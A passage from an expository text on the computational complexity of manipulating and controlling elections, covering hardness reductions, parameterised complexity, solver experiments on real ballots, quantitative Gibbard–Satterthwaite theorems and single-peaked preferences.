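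Under Condorcet's rule, it is NP-hard to find any successful set of voters to delete, even if the chair may delete as many as they like. Bui and colleagues call this surprising, because under plurality or approval the chair can delete everybody who doesn't support p. They reduced the hitting set problem, which asks whether k elements are enough to hit every set in a list. The election has a candidate for each set, further candidates d₁ to dₖ₊₁, and two more called p and e:

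| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | All sets, then every d except d₁, then p, d₁, e |
| 1 for each i from 2 to k + 1 | Every d except dᵢ, then p, dᵢ, e, then all sets |
| 1 for each element | The sets without this element, then e, p, every d, then the sets with this element |

Suppose the chair deletes the voter in the first two rows who ranks dᵢ just below p. Each remaining voter then ranks exactly one of dᵢ and e above p, so p can't beat both. All k + 1 of these voters must therefore stay, and among them p leads e by k + 1 votes. Every element voter prefers e to p, so at most k element voters can stay. But p trails each d by k − 1 votes among the same k + 1 voters, so p needs at least k element voters to overtake it. Exactly k element voters must therefore stay, and p then beats a set candidate only if one of the k elements belongs to that set. A successful deletion therefore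 solves the hitting set problem.

If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate an NP-complete partition problem, whatever the voting rule. A partition problem has no limit k, so any split that makes p win is a solution. One could rank these solutions by some measure, such as how evenly they divide the voters, but an approximation algorithm would still have to output a successful split whenever one exists. It would therefore also decide whether one exists, which is the NP-complete problem.

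These results partly address the objection to worst-case hardness, since an attacker can't always get around the hardness by accepting a larger attack than necessary. But they are also worst-case results.

### Few voters or few candidates

NP-hardness measures effort against the length of the whole input. Parameterised complexity also looks at one feature of the input, such as the number of voters. If s is the length of the input and k is the size of this feature, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable when some algorithm solves it in at most

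f(k) · sᶜ steps,

where c is a constant and f may grow very fast. The exponent of s must not depend on k. An algorithm that takes sᵏ steps is also polynomial for every fixed k, but it becomes useless much sooner.

*Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) studies adding and deleting candidates when there are few voters. One of its examples is a hiring committee in which a few professors choose among hundreds of applicants. The members may know one another well enough to predict each other's votes, so the usual assumption of full information is fairly realistic here.

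Under plurality, someone who wants p to win by deleting candidates can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a group of voters who are to vote for p.
2. Delete every candidate whom any of them ranks above p.
3. While some rival has more votes than the group has members, delete that rival.
4. If the number of deletions is within the limit, stop. Otherwise, try another group.

With n voters there are 2ⁿ groups, and with m candidates the algorithm takes about m · n · 2ⁿ steps. Here is what that means for 300 applicants, at a billion steps per second:

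| Committee members | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 million | 3 milliseconds |
| 20 | 6 billion | 6 seconds |
| 50 | 17 billion billion | More than 500 years |

Trying every set of applicants to delete would take about 10⁹⁰ attempts, regardless of the committee's size. The general problem is NP-hard, but that does not make it impractical to solve for the committee of ten.

Other rules hold up better. The table gives the constructive results of Chen and colleagues with the number of voters as the parameter.

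| Rule | Adding candidates | Deleting candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Probably not fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Veto | Probably not fixed-parameter tractable | Probably not fixed-parameter tractable |
| Borda | NP-hard with 10 voters | NP-hard with 10 voters |
| Copeland | NP-hard with 20 voters | NP-hard with 26 voters |
| Maximin | NP-hard with 10 voters | Easy |

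For veto with m candidates and n voters, the algorithm takes about mⁿ · m · n steps, which is more than 10²⁸ for 300 candidates and ten voters. Destructive control is either easy or fixed-parameter tractable under all five rules.

The Borda proof encodes an NP-complete problem in only ten ballots. The problem is vertex cover on graphs in which each vertex has three edges. Four colours are enough to colour the edges of such a graph so that no two edges of the same colour meet. Two ballots encode the edges of each colour, and two more adjust the scores. The candidates are p, one other candidate, and all the vertices and edges. Every edge starts one point ahead of p. Deleting a vertex takes six points from each edge that ends there and five points from every other candidate. So p catches up with every edge exactly when every edge touches a deleted vertex.

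If the number of candidates is the parameter, control problems nearly always become fixed-parameter tractable. Using the number of changes as the parameter usually helps less. For example, Walsh cites a proof that control of plurality by adding candidates is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates added. Even a fixed-parameter tractable problem may not have a practical algorithm. Bui and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that takes 2ᵏn³ steps, which is too many to run when k = 100.

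Small changes to the rules of control can also restore hardness. Suppose a committee that rejects one applicant must also reject a group of others, such as everyone with a weaker publication record. If these groups can be arbitrary, constructive control by deleting candidates is NP-hard even with a single voter. The voter ranks some candidates above p, and the chair must delete them all using as few groups as possible, which is the set cover problem again.

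### Hard problems on real ballots

Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2014), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, tried to solve NP-hard deletion problems exactly. They wrote each problem as an integer program and ran CPLEX, a commercial solver, on an ordinary desktop computer. They used 627 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library that includes political elections, sports results and comparisons of search engines. The sets had up to 14,081 voters and up to 242 candidates. In each case, the chair's goal was to make the first candidate on the list the sole winner with as few deletions as possible.

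| Problem | Slowest instance | All 627 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, deleting voters | 0.08 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Maximin, deleting voters | 28 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Bucklin, deleting voters | 93 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Plurality, deleting candidates | 5.4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Bucklin, deleting candidates | 8.5 hours | 28 hours |

The solver found a smallest attack, or proved that there was none, in every instance. The Condorcet row is the most striking, because this is the problem for which even unlimited deletion is NP-hard, yet the instances that make it hard did not turn up in the library. However, most of the elections were small. Fewer than ten candidates ran in 523 of them, and half of those 523 had at most 21 voters. Some real instances also take a lot of computing time, as with Bucklin, though 8.5 hours would hardly deter anyone who wanted to rig an important election.

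### Random changes to random ballots

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any reasonable rule can be manipulated in at least one election. If only one election in a trillion were manipulable, there would be no need for complexity as a protection. Quantitative versions of the theorem give a lower bound on how often manipulation works. They assume that each voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely. They also assume that the rule is ε-far from every rule that nobody can manipulate, meaning that turning it into one would change the winner in at least a share ε of all possible elections.

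Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, considered manipulation without any calculation, in which a randomly chosen voter replaces their ballot with a random one. With n voters, this gives the voter a better result with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where C is a constant. If the rule is neutral, meaning it treats all candidates alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/n.

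The proof uses Arrow's theorem, which concerns combining individual rankings into a collective one. If random manipulation rarely works, the choice between a and b can depend only slightly on where voters rank c. One can then construct from the voting rule a method that orders each pair of candidates using only the voters' preferences between those two, and that seldom produces a cycle. Under a quantitative form of Arrow's theorem, any such method is close to a dictatorship or nearly always puts the same candidate at the top or bottom. The original voting rule must then be close to a dictatorship or to a rule that chooses between only two candidates.

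With three candidates there are only six possible ballots, so this theorem doesn't bear on computational difficulty. In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) extended it to neutral rules with four or more candidates. In their version, the random change can be just a shuffle of four adjacent candidates on the voter's ballot. A voter who can work out the winner for any given ballot needs to test at most 24 orders for each group of four neighbours. With 20 candidates, that is at most 408 ballots out of more than two billion billion possible ones. Isaksson and colleagues concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

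Neutrality was a restrictive assumption, because many ordinary rules lack it. Suppose two voters disagree about two candidates, a and b, and the rule elects a. If it doesn't matter who cast which ballot, a must still win when the voters exchange ballots. But exchanging the ballots has the same effect as exchanging the candidates' names, so a neutral rule would have to elect b. A rule that ignores who cast which ballot therefore can't be neutral in this case. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the assumption and proved a theorem that covers every rule that is ε-far from the non-manipulable ones, with three or more candidates.

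In both theorems, the chance of success falls only polynomially as the numbers of voters n and candidates m grow. The guaranteed values are nevertheless tiny:

| Theorem | Chance that a random shuffle succeeds is at least | For n = 100, m = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Isaksson and colleagues | ε² / (10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴) | 10⁻⁵³ |
| Mossel and Rácz | ε¹⁵ / (10⁴¹ n⁶⁸ m¹⁶⁷) | 10⁻³⁵⁹ |

The guaranteed chance of success is too low to make an attack worthwhile. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them, so the true chance may be far higher. The theorems therefore don't settle whether manipulation is common or very rare in elections of ordinary size. Under plurality, according to Friedgut and colleagues, the share of elections that a given voter can manipulate is at most on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. With a million voters, that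 is roughly one in a thousand.

Friedgut and colleagues also give reasons why the complexity approach is not hopeless. Real votes are not uniformly random, and no such theorem can hold for every distribution, because any rule looks safe on a distribution that contains only elections nobody can manipulate. It may also be that only a few voters can find a manipulation efficiently.

### How large a coalition needs to be

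A coalition has better odds than a single voter. Walsh describes a theorem of Procaccia and Rosenschein that covers most scoring rules and many distributions of votes. As the number of voters n grows, a coalition's chance of changing the result tends to 0 if its size grows more slowly than √n, and to 1 if its size grows faster.

The square root comes from the size of a typical lead. If 10,000 people choose between two candidates by tossing coins, the standard deviation of the lead is √10,000 = 100 votes. The lead is below 10 votes only about 8 percent of the time, so a coalition of 10 seldom matters. A lead would have to be at least ten standard deviations to withstand a coalition of 1,000.

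Xia and Conitzer proved a similar result for a large class of rules that includes STV. A coalition well below a threshold size is probably too small to change the outcome, while one well above it can probably make any candidate win with little effort. Hard instances would therefore have to involve mostly coalitions near the threshold.

Walsh's own experiments looked for these hard instances. They covered two problems that are NP-hard for different reasons:

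| Rule | Manipulators | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| STV | One voter | Many candidates and many rounds |
| Veto | A coalition with weights | Dividing the weight between rivals |

The ballots came from uniform random distributions, from distributions in which voters tend to agree, and from real elections. For STV, a simple recursive algorithm found a manipulation or ruled one out in reasonable time, even with hundreds of candidates. For veto, difficult instances appeared when votes were highly correlated and the election was "hung", so that the coalition had only just enough weight. Adding one independent voter made these instances easy.

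The veto example from the section on weights shows why. The manipulators there need vetoes of weight 6 against each of the rivals a and b, which uses up their total weight of 12. If another voter, of weight 4, vetoes a, the manipulators need only 2 more against a and 6 against b. That leaves 4 of their 12 to spare, so many ways of dividing their vetoes between a and b will work.

In many NP-complete problems, the hard instances cluster around a sharp boundary between instances that almost always have a solution and instances that almost never do. Walsh often found a gradual change instead, like those in problems with fast algorithms. An earlier experiment by Coleman and Teague suggested that STV was a little more resistant to manipulation. Small coalitions could usually change the order of elimination, but a simple greedy method failed to find a manipulation in most random elections.

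### Electorates on a line

Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Walsh asked in 2007 whether hard manipulation problems stay hard when preferences are single-peaked. He proved that STV stays NP-hard to manipulate with weighted voters and three candidates. But "The shield that never was", by Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, showed that many other hardness results no longer hold under this restriction.

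The NP-hardness of manipulating veto with weighted voters is one of the results that disappear when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the candidates stand in the order a, b, c. No voter with single-peaked preferences ranks b last, so b never receives a veto from such a voter. If the manipulators' ballots must also be single-peaked, b always wins. Manipulators who want to help a can do no better than veto c, and a then ties with b if no one else vetoes a. They don't have to divide their weight between two candidates, so they no longer face a Partition problem.

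Single-peaked preferences simplify control under Condorcet's rule even more. Anyone who prefers a distant candidate on the left to p also prefers p's immediate left neighbour to p, and the same holds on the right. So p beats everyone if p beats the nearest candidate on each side. The nine-voter election is single-peaked in the order a, b, c, so a chair who wants a to win needs to consider only b, its only neighbour. Five voters prefer b to a and four prefer a to b, so deleting any two of the five is enough. In unrestricted electorates, making a candidate win by deleting voters is NP-hard and has no approximation.

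Faliszewski and colleagues explain that single-peakedness can rule out the collections of ballots that the hardness proofs need. Even in a single-peaked electorate, though, manipulation can become harder with fewer candidates. If each weighted voter vetoes three candidates, manipulation is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five, and easy again with six or more.

How much this matters depends on how closely real voters' preferences fit an ordering of the candidates along a line. The theorems assume that every voter's preferences fit, so a few voters with other priorities are enough to break the assumption. But the hardness proofs rely on much less plausible electorates, built from triples, graphs and logical formulas.

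### What the shield still offers

After reviewing most of these objections in 2010, Faliszewski and colleagues still thought that complexity "may truly be the key to defending elections". NP-hardness does mean that, unless P equals NP, no attack algorithm is both fast and always correct. A further theorem shows that P would also equal NP if a fast algorithm solved an NP-hard problem correctly on all but polynomially many inputs of each length.

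That limit is weaker than it sounds, because an algorithm could fail on a billion billion of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs of length 1,000 and still be right almost always. The theorem on the density of failures under the artificial rules described earlier has the same weakness.

NP-hardness by itself doesn't imply that hard instances are common, because one can turn any NP-hard problem into another that is easy on nearly all inputs. The new problem adds a long string of zeros to each original instance, and the answer is "no" for any input without that string. The new problem is still NP-hard, but a random input almost never has the required zeros.

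Some researchers have tried to make manipulation harder by changing the voting rule. Conitzer and Sandholm added a preliminary round to plurality, in which candidates meet in pairs and the losers drop out. Walsh reports that manipulation then becomes NP-hard if the organiser announces the pairs before the vote, and PSPACE-hard if the organiser alternates between drawing pairs and collecting votes. But PSPACE-hardness is also a worst-case result, so the objection to NP-hardness results still applies. The extra round also makes the rule more complicated for voters.

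A stronger guarantee would need a proof that a voting rule is hard to attack on average. Leonid Levin developed a theory of problems that are hard in this sense, and Faliszewski and colleagues would like to see such proofs for important voting rules. Levin's theory is difficult to apply. Its results also depend on the assumed distribution of inputs, so a useful proof would need a distribution that resembles how people actually vote.
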